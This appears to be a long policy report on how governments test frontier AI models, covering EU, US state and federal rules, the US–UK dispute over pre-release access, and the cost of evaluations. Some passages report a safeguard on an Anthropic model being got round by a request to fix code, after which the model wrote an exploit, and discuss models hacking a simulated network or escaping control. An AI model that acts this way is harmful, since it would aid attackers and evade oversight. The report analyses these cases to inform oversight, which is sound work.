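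But the British test would have to meet the Code's standards. The quick assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after the model's release, would fall well short of the 20 business days that the Code gives as appropriate for most evaluations. A British report on hacking and biology would not cover loss of control and manipulation, so somebody else would have to test for those. The AI Office could still reach its own conclusion or evaluate Heron itself. This is considerably less than mutual recognition, but it could spare a developer a lot of repeated work.

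Secret American tests are harder to use under the Code. Developers may redact a model report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. If such a law covered CAISI's results on Heron, the developer could leave them out without breaking the Code, but the AI Office would learn nothing from them. An informal request from the White House would not seem to justify the redaction.

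The Code also lets signatories rely on international standards where these overlap with its provisions. It names the international network of institutes as a possible source of information about new risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. A shared testing standard could therefore fit into the EU's system without a new law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code might in turn shape what the rest of the world expects of developers.

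European technical standards for these models don't exist yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their adoption in August 2027 or later, and the Code serves in their place until then. The standards will carry more legal weight than the Code, because the Act presumes that a developer who follows them has met the duties they cover. They could also specify the methods that the Code leaves open, but if an American standard specified different ones, Heron's developer might have to test twice.

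## State laws and voluntary federal tests in the United States

EU law requires developers to assess their most capable models, but no American federal law does. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which mainly govern what developers write down and publish. The federal government tests models only by agreement with their developers. Any complaint from Heron's developer about differing American rules would therefore be mostly about paperwork, because the states do not make it repeat any tests.

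### Three states, one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of the same template.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
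|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| What the developer must assess | Catastrophic risks, by its own methods | Same | Same |
| What it must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Test set by the state | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
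| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The states also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

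A frontier developer is one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. If Heron's original training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and its fine-tuning another 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report serious incidents, but it only has to publish basic facts about its model, such as the release date and intended uses. A hospital that buys access to Heron has no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build on them.

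A fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to the full set of duties. If Heron's developer would lose $50 million in sales by waiting a month to fix a weak filter, that fine gives it little reason to wait. A state could fine several violations, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would be embarrassing, but the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a much stronger threat.

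### What the states leave to the developer

None of these laws requires Heron's developer to run a particular test. *California SB 53* (2025) requires it to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds, how it assesses models against them, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside testers. The developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

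This amounts to an indirect duty to test. If the framework promises ten attempts at each of the 100 programs, the developer has to make all ten, but a rival could promise one attempt and make only that. Both could comply with the law in all three states, and Californians who read that Heron found 89 flaws and the rival's model found 20 still couldn't tell which model is better at hacking.

By the day of release, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can apparently comply even if there were none. It can redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the original for five years. The EU's AI Office receives much more than this, including samples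 of a model's answers, but the European public doesn't.

California's rules also cover risks from developers' internal use of their models, which most pre-deployment tests miss. About every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of these risks. If Heron spends six months writing code for its own developer before it goes on sale, the state could learn about the risks during that time.

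The audit requirement in Illinois is the largest difference between the three laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it has no equivalent in California or New York. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require that they be read on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

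But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own framework, and does not have to retest the model. If the developer committed in its framework to ten attempts per program and made only three, a competent auditor should notice. If it committed to only one, the auditor could find it fully compliant even though the test was poor. An audit makes Heron's score of 20 more credible but no easier to compare with a rival's 89.

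Most of the other differences between the states have even less to do with testing. New York and Illinois both forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement that includes details of their ownership. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and every year in Illinois. Neither state requires developers to show that the model passed a test. A company could therefore lose its right to sell Heron in Chicago more easily for failing to list its shareholders than because the model scored high on a hacking test.

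Deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ too. California normally allows 15 days and Illinois 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, but it then has less time to find out what happened than California alone would allow.

### How common is the baseline?

OpenAI says that states are building a common baseline for the whole country. Lehane says its core elements are a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In his account, California created the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added verification.

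Lehane's description is largely right about disclosure and incidents but wrong about audits, at least for now, because two of the three states don't require them. It combines the existing baseline with the one OpenAI would like.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The texts of the laws better support the first description, and some of the supposed differences between them don't exist. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois improved on California's SB 53 by requiring anonymous internal reporting for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 already requires all of that.

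Where the laws differ, the strictest state will often set the rule for everyone. Heron's developer sells the same model in Illinois and California, so it is unlikely to write a weaker safety framework for California. Once an auditor has checked the framework for Illinois, Californians get most of the benefit even though their state has not passed an audit law.

### A classified test for hacking

The federal government's approach includes real tests but makes very little public, which is almost the reverse of the states' approach. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it.

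Under the order, Heron's developer could ask the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, would decide with the help of the classified test. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing Heron to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They would choose these partners together. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or any requirement for approval before release.

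The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the plan could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too little time to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets and didn't define a covered model.

Stanciuc reported that the framework was ready by the August deadline and that, according to a White House official, talks on the next steps had begun. But CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what participating developers had agreed to.

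Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions but harder to justify for the threshold or the number of attempts. If the NSA allows only one attempt per program without disclosing that limit, Britain could learn that Heron is not a covered model and wrongly conclude that it is weak at hacking.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which makes errors harder to catch. Mingyan Liu objects to this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments, and accepts that this would take more time and resources. The change seems sensible. These centres don't depend on developers for money, though they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their approval would therefore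 do more to reassure the public that companies received no favours than that the assessments were free of political pressure.

The system may also not be entirely voluntary, because a developer that saw the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June may not feel free to refuse an invitation.

### Could CAISI run a national test?

The classified test covers only hacking, but CAISI has a broader remit. Its parent body's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials then told CAISI to remove the announcement, according to the Hindustan Times' *White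 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. Some colleagues were unhappy because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If those colleagues were right, Heron's developer could face two federal hacking tests before any foreign government had asked for one.

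Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, three months after the order's 60 days had ended.

The centre has also lost two directors. In April the White House asked a new director, who had worked at Anthropic, to resign days after he was appointed. His replacement left after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has served as acting director as well. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others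 thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

CAISI's $10 million a year would probably pay for a standard hacking test. Ten attempts at UK AISI's largest published cyber range can use a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 per model at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Staff are the main expense. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

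Laboratory trials would be much harder to afford. The trial by Hong and colleagues took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $30 an hour, that time would cost $678,000, or almost 7% of CAISI's budget, and CAISI would also have to pay for a laboratory and supervisors. It could perhaps run one such trial a year, but not one for every new model.

More money, which OpenAI has asked for, would help with this, but it wouldn't give CAISI permission to publish. A national standard is useful to a state, a foreign government or a rival developer only if they can see the method and trust that officials haven't edited the result. OpenAI's June blueprint would partly address this by requiring the developer to publish CAISI's findings. But the developer and the White House would then control the only two copies of the report, and both might want a quick release. CAISI could currently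 run a standard test for the administration, but not one that other governments could rely on.

### The White House Accord

Since September, the administration has given developers more of the work. On September 29, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies had signed the EU Code. Meta signed the accord after refusing the Code.

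Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It also promised to have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

CNA (2026) reported that the administration and the companies agreed on dates when they met on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
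- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls in place. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would be a real improvement, and it would probably come sooner than Congress or any state legislature could have required it.

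The accord still does not set a common test. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither names a shared auditor nor specifies a method. The six companies can each hire a different auditor, and those auditors may check different controls in different ways. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may settle on a shared method later. For now, Heron's developer could truthfully say that its auditor had approved its controls, but a customer would not know whether a rival's auditor had applied a stricter test.

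### Should Congress replace the state laws?

OpenAI argues for a federal law that would pre-empt state rules partly on grounds of competence, since no state has CAISI's access to classified information about weapons.

State laws with national effects also face a serious objection about fairness. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, but its audit rule will in practice cover every large developer that wants to do business there, and voters in the other 49 states had no say in it. OpenAI, however, supports the Illinois rule.

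The cost argument for pre-emption is weaker. Since none of the three states prescribes a test, replacing their laws would spare Heron's developer some filings and deadlines but hardly any testing. Pre-emption would spare developers much more if other states were about to introduce their own tests, and it makes good sense as a precaution against fifty different hacking tests. Congress could get most of that benefit by forbidding states to prescribe technical tests while leaving their disclosure and audit rules in place.

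The usual reply is that the states acted because Congress didn't. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. In July the Congressional Research Service could point only to proposals, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would make developers evaluate certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. If Congress pre-empted state law before passing a rule of its own, the public would lose the published frameworks with nothing to replace them.

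States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a problem this could solve, which is that governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 makes developers produce evidence that can inform later laws, including federal ones. Several people behind the report now have a stake in the outcome, since one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another works for the California office that administers SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Their interests differ, though, and the reasoning doesn't depend on who they work for.

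The experiment is not very clean. When one state raises its minimum wage, economists can compare it with its neighbour, but nobody can compare an audited Heron in Illinois with an unaudited Heron in Indiana, because both states have the same model. Illinois can still show whether audits find anything, how much they cost and whether enough qualified auditors exist. Congress would need to know all of this before it required audits everywhere.

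However, Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require developers' first audits until 2028, so a federal law that replaced it in 2027 would end the trial before it produced any results. Congress would do better to pass a federal testing requirement first and decide whether to replace the state audits after it has seen a few.

California and Illinois have also sought uniform rules within their own borders. California's law overrides any that its cities and counties adopt on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Illinois reserves the subject for the state.

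### When a state accepts another regime

A state can reduce duplication without waiting for Congress to override its law. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting serious incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal rules, California will treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules. Heron's developer might then avoid filing a second incident report, but would still have to publish its framework and its report on the model.

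The clause could make a voluntary federal standard binding without any action by Congress. The standard can be guidance that the federal government would not enforce, but once a developer has chosen to follow it in place of California's rules, failing to do so violates California law.

The Illinois senate's text goes further and treats a developer that follows a designated federal standard as complying with the whole Act. The standard must match the state's approach to catastrophic risk and incident reporting, and must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House Accord seems to qualify, because the order doesn't require audits and the accord doesn't set rules for reporting incidents to the government.

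Neither California nor Illinois accepts foreign rules under these clauses. In a 2025 letter to the governor of California, OpenAI had asked for recognition of international as well as federal safety frameworks. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, comes closer to this. Under the bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet certain duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU Code, or through an agreement with a federal agency.

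Illinois would give up little safety by choosing the European option. The Code calls for more testing than any of the three state laws, including outside evaluation in most cases, and Heron's developer has already signed it. Illinois might still want a public report, since most of what the developer sends to Brussels is confidential.

The federal option is riskier because an agreement to let CAISI test a model doesn't show how the model performed. Under the kind of agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI made, the developer could meet the state's requirement without the state or the public seeing the results. Illinois could avoid this by accepting a federal agreement only if it covered the same risks as the state's law and let the developer publish the results.

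## Washington's request to test models before Britain does

The American rules described so far add to the work of Heron's developer, but none of them stops another government from testing the model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two companies to keep Britain from testing their models until the United States had done so. It dropped the request within weeks, according to British press reports, but the episode is the clearest case so far of one country's testing interfering with another's.

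### The June order

In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, only a few days after their release. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified the flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same.

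The government blocked access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut both models down worldwide overnight. It may have had no other quick way to comply, because an online service can't easily tell which customers are foreign nationals, some of whom live in the United States. Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Taken literally, a ban on foreign nationals would also cover most of the scientists at UK AISI.

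Later that month the White House made a request rather than an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

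By August, the government was also approving the lists of partners that received early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's unnamed sources disagreed.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of approved American organisations. UK AISI did not receive the model, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic also released models without British tests in March 2024, so the claim is true only of recent years.

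Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but Anthropic's announcement suggests that the company was not acting alone. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Washington therefore seems to have had a say in who got the model, though it is still unclear whether it told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI.

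Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made a wider request, asking Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these launches, but neither company had confirmed the connection when the article appeared.

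Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The evidence for the White House's request is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources. Politico cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. It is still very likely that the White House made the request, because officials of both governments said so and Britain had little to gain from inventing it.

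It is less clear how widely the request applies. The American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", but only weeks earlier UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have tested Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official claimed. The British government is unlikely to clarify this. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had given UK AISI early access, the government answered that it "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

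### Why the tests have to run in turn

Sending both governments the same test results would remove a duplicate requirement, but it would not address Washington's request to withhold the model from Britain for now.

A government adds its whole testing time to the total if it waits for others to finish, but may add none if it tests at the same time. Suppose the American review takes 30 days, the longest period in Trump's executive order, and the British one takes 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. If both governments receive Heron on the same day, both will finish by day 30. If Britain has to wait for the United States, it will finish on day 58. If Canada and Japan then test for 28 days each, one after the other, the last result will arrive on day 114.

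The wait could be even longer, because the American official said the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Testing Heron may take 30 days, but fixing any weaknesses the tests find could take much longer. In Britain, a government monitoring service recently cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune. Britain would finish testing Heron on day 66 if American agencies needed eight days for repairs after their tests, and on day 108 if they needed 50.

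If the developer had planned to release Heron on day 30, it could wait for Britain, which would delay the release everywhere, or release on time and let UK AISI test the model afterwards. Testing afterwards might be acceptable if only a few trusted partners have the model. UK AISI can work fast. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports, for example, that it published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. But if Heron is already on general sale when the British testers find a way round its filters, criminals may have found it too.

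The developer could also sell Heron only in the United States at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. That would prevent misuse by customers in Britain, but an attacker with access in America could still use Heron against British hospitals, and the hospitals couldn't use it to find their own weaknesses.

Finally, the developer could ignore Washington's request and give Britain the model. This would probably be legal, since the White House had only made a request and the June order on Anthropic's models was no longer in force. But Washington could respond with another export order. Britain has much less leverage over the developer, because its access depends on voluntary agreements and, as Farrell points out, it lacks the EU's enforcement powers. A sensible company forced to choose between the two governments will therefore side with Washington.

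A British law that made testing a condition of sale would change this calculation, but it might not lead to a test. If Washington prohibited early sharing and Britain required it, the developer could obey both by not selling Heron in Britain. Such a law wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it in Britain.

### The security reason and the British reply

Washington's reason is a serious one. In December, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, but any government would want to look for security flaws in its own systems before a model like this spread.

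Keeping the model from UK AISI, however, does little to protect American systems. A British test endangers them only if the institute loses control of the model or another part of the British government misuses it. Theft is a real risk, but Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a number of American organisations, from which it could also have been stolen. UK AISI could avoid holding the weights by testing on the developer's own computers. Security is therefore a better reason for strict conditions on British testers, and perhaps a short head start for American ones, than for an open-ended wait.

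The American review also covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Washington cannot stop British testers from examining an openly released Chinese model such as Kimi K3. Under the September request, Britain could therefore have learned how well a Chinese model hacks before it learned the same about an American one.

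British officials played down the request in public. They stressed in a statement that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". This is a fair argument for having a second tester, but it doesn't give Washington a reason to let that tester start on the same day as its own.

The two leaders disagreed more about global standards. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was in New York for the UN General Assembly that week, and told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". He hoped Britain could be an "honest broker" between other countries. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Burnham has since promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

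In June a minister told the House of Commons that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That respect evidently wasn't enough once Washington asked to test models first. The same minister said the government wanted to build strength in technologies that others can't do without, such as AI hardware, which could give Britain something to bargain with. A white paper from the University of Surrey argues that Britain can't realistically compete directly with the United States and China, and should look for other ways to keep its freedom to protect its own networks.

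### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The newspaper credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

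Narayan confirmed part of this in a speech the next day, saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the laboratories to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. His wording did not acknowledge that Britain had ever lost access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

He also said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, but the one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of Google's model is weak evidence that Washington had withdrawn the request. The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that it had done so for OpenAI, although it is unclear whether UK AISI received that model before its release. They are not evidence about Anthropic or Mythos 5.1.

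When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was still very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Would a common test have helped?

Even if the two governments had agreed in 2025 on the same 100 programs, ten attempts and scoring, the White House could still have asked Heron's developer to wait in September 2026. UK AISI would then have had no model to run the test on.

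A common testing method could have reduced the delay if Washington had shared its results. Britain could have read the American score of 89, understood how the testers got it, and spent its own time on safeguards or biology. If that had cut the British test from 28 days to 10, Britain would have finished on day 40 instead of day 58. But the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly made the September request, was among the officials who had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so Britain would have needed a private channel to get the results.

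Even a full American report would not be a substitute for access to the model. Without access, Britain couldn't run a second test that might reveal an error in the first. It would also have less time to defend itself, because the government needs the model to scan its own systems for weaknesses. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and deal with more than a thousand weaknesses.

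Access therefore needs a fairly specific agreement between governments. Britain and the United States had agreed to cooperate on AI safety in April 2024, and their institutes had tested models jointly, but Washington still made its request. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed in November 2026, is even vaguer about what each side must do. In it, the two countries promise to explore sharing good practice in testing, which may improve their methods, but neither can guarantee the other access to American models.

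A more useful agreement would limit the American head start. If Washington tested Heron alone for ten days and Britain then began its 28-day test while the American one continued, Britain would finish on day 38. The United States would have time to deal with the most urgent weaknesses, and the developer would know in advance how long it had to wait. The agreement could let Washington extend the ten days for a particular model if it gave Britain a reason.

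Trump's dislike of global standards needn't rule this out. His administration reportedly restored British access less than three weeks after he called worldwide regulation a globalist scheme, which suggests he can reject common rules and still let an ally test American models. Making such a promise last would be harder. After June, the R Street Institute, an American think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any laboratory. Unless an agreement limited that power too, Washington could promise Britain access to Heron and then withdraw it overnight.

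The October arrangement also seems to be for Britain alone. In April the British technology secretary said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If Canada can't get Heron before release, it will have to rely on Britain's findings, and Britain may hesitate to share results that Washington would rather keep between the two governments.

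## What divergent requirements cost a developer

If Britain can't start testing a new model until the United States has finished, the delay will probably cost a large developer more than the British test does. Computing is usually the smallest expense in testing. Skilled staff cost much more, and a few weeks of lost sales can cost more than both. A small developer loses less by waiting, but it may not be able to afford the staff.

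### Computing

The computing power for a standard hacking test is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If that average held for all 95 of the institute's hacking tasks, ten attempts at each would cost about $9,500.

Testing a model on a simulated network costs more per attempt. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) cites an AISI paper in which the best run by Claude Opus 4.6, with 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and lasted around ten hours. Claude Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so ten attempts with it would cost about $4,000.

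Broad tests of agents cost even more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is about $4,400 per model. Running each benchmark eight times would give more reliable results but cost about $36,000 per model.

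The choice of tools and settings can affect the cost of testing more than the choice of test. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another, built on a different model, cost $171 and scored 42%. If two governments require different tools for testing Heron, one set of tools may cost its developer several times as much as the other without showing any more about the model.

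Failed attempts are also expensive. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, running nine models cost $125,606, and 62% of that was spent on failed attempts. A failed attempt cost about $57 on average, compared with about $28 for a successful one. Hacking tests probably follow the same pattern, because a model can stop when it finds the flag but may use its whole budget if it doesn't. If so, the most expensive tasks will be those at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, which a government most needs to include.

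Computing may not stay cheap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. Suppose a future test of Heron has 50 week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and 2 billion tokens per attempt. At $4 per million tokens, roughly what the Mythos figure implies, the test would cost $4 million. If four governments each insisted on their own run, the total would be $16 million, unless prices fell first.

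Shortcuts that reduce the computing needed for testing help less than they used to. Researchers have cut it by a factor of 100 or more for some fixed sets of questions and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face puts the best reduction for agent tests at only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A government also needs more than a ranking. If the threshold is 50 flaws, it has to know whether Heron finds 45 or 55, and a ranking only shows whether Heron does better than its rival.

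### Staff, outside evaluators and access

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what CAISI would need to do its job properly. It put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, and the cost of monitoring AI and running evaluations at $13.7 million a year. The computing budget was 8% of the budget for personnel and overheads. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI more money, so it had a reason to plan for a large staff, but this affects the total more than the ratio of computing to staff costs.

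When UK AISI tests Heron, British taxpayers pay the testers, while the developer pays the engineers who arrange access, answer questions and check the results. If nine governments test Heron, they will therefore pay for much of the duplicated work.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a draft of the AI Act would cost a developer about €1.41 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The estimate covered only work that developers weren't already doing. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter binding rules, used the draft it considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

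| Item | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €644,000 | Five staff for just over five months |
| Outside evaluation | €410,000 | Three months of work, with a 90% chance of needing a second evaluation |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | Similar to the cost for a high-risk AI system |

Almost half of the money for outside evaluation would pay the developer's own employees to support the evaluators. The experts would work only ten days a month at $3,000 a day, for a total of 30 expert-days per evaluation.

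The estimate of 30 expert-days now looks too low. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most risks, and developers must cover four risks. With three experts spending 20 days on each risk, Heron would need 240 expert-days. At the same rate, its cost would rise from $90,000 to $720,000. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could add more than all the items in the table combined.

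Providing secure access also costs money, though few figures have been published. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the EU Code doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for. The paper proposes three standard levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

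Standard levels could save developers money even if every government kept its own tests. Suppose four engineers need two months to build a secure environment for white-box testing. At $350,000 a year each, that costs about $233,000. If three governments set different security rules, the developer may have to build three environments. Under common rules, it could build one and let each government bring its own 100 programs.

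### Reports and legal work

The US Commerce Department has estimated how much time reporting alone would take, without any new tests. A rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to notify the government every quarter and answer questions about their security and red-teaming results. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all covered companies, and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

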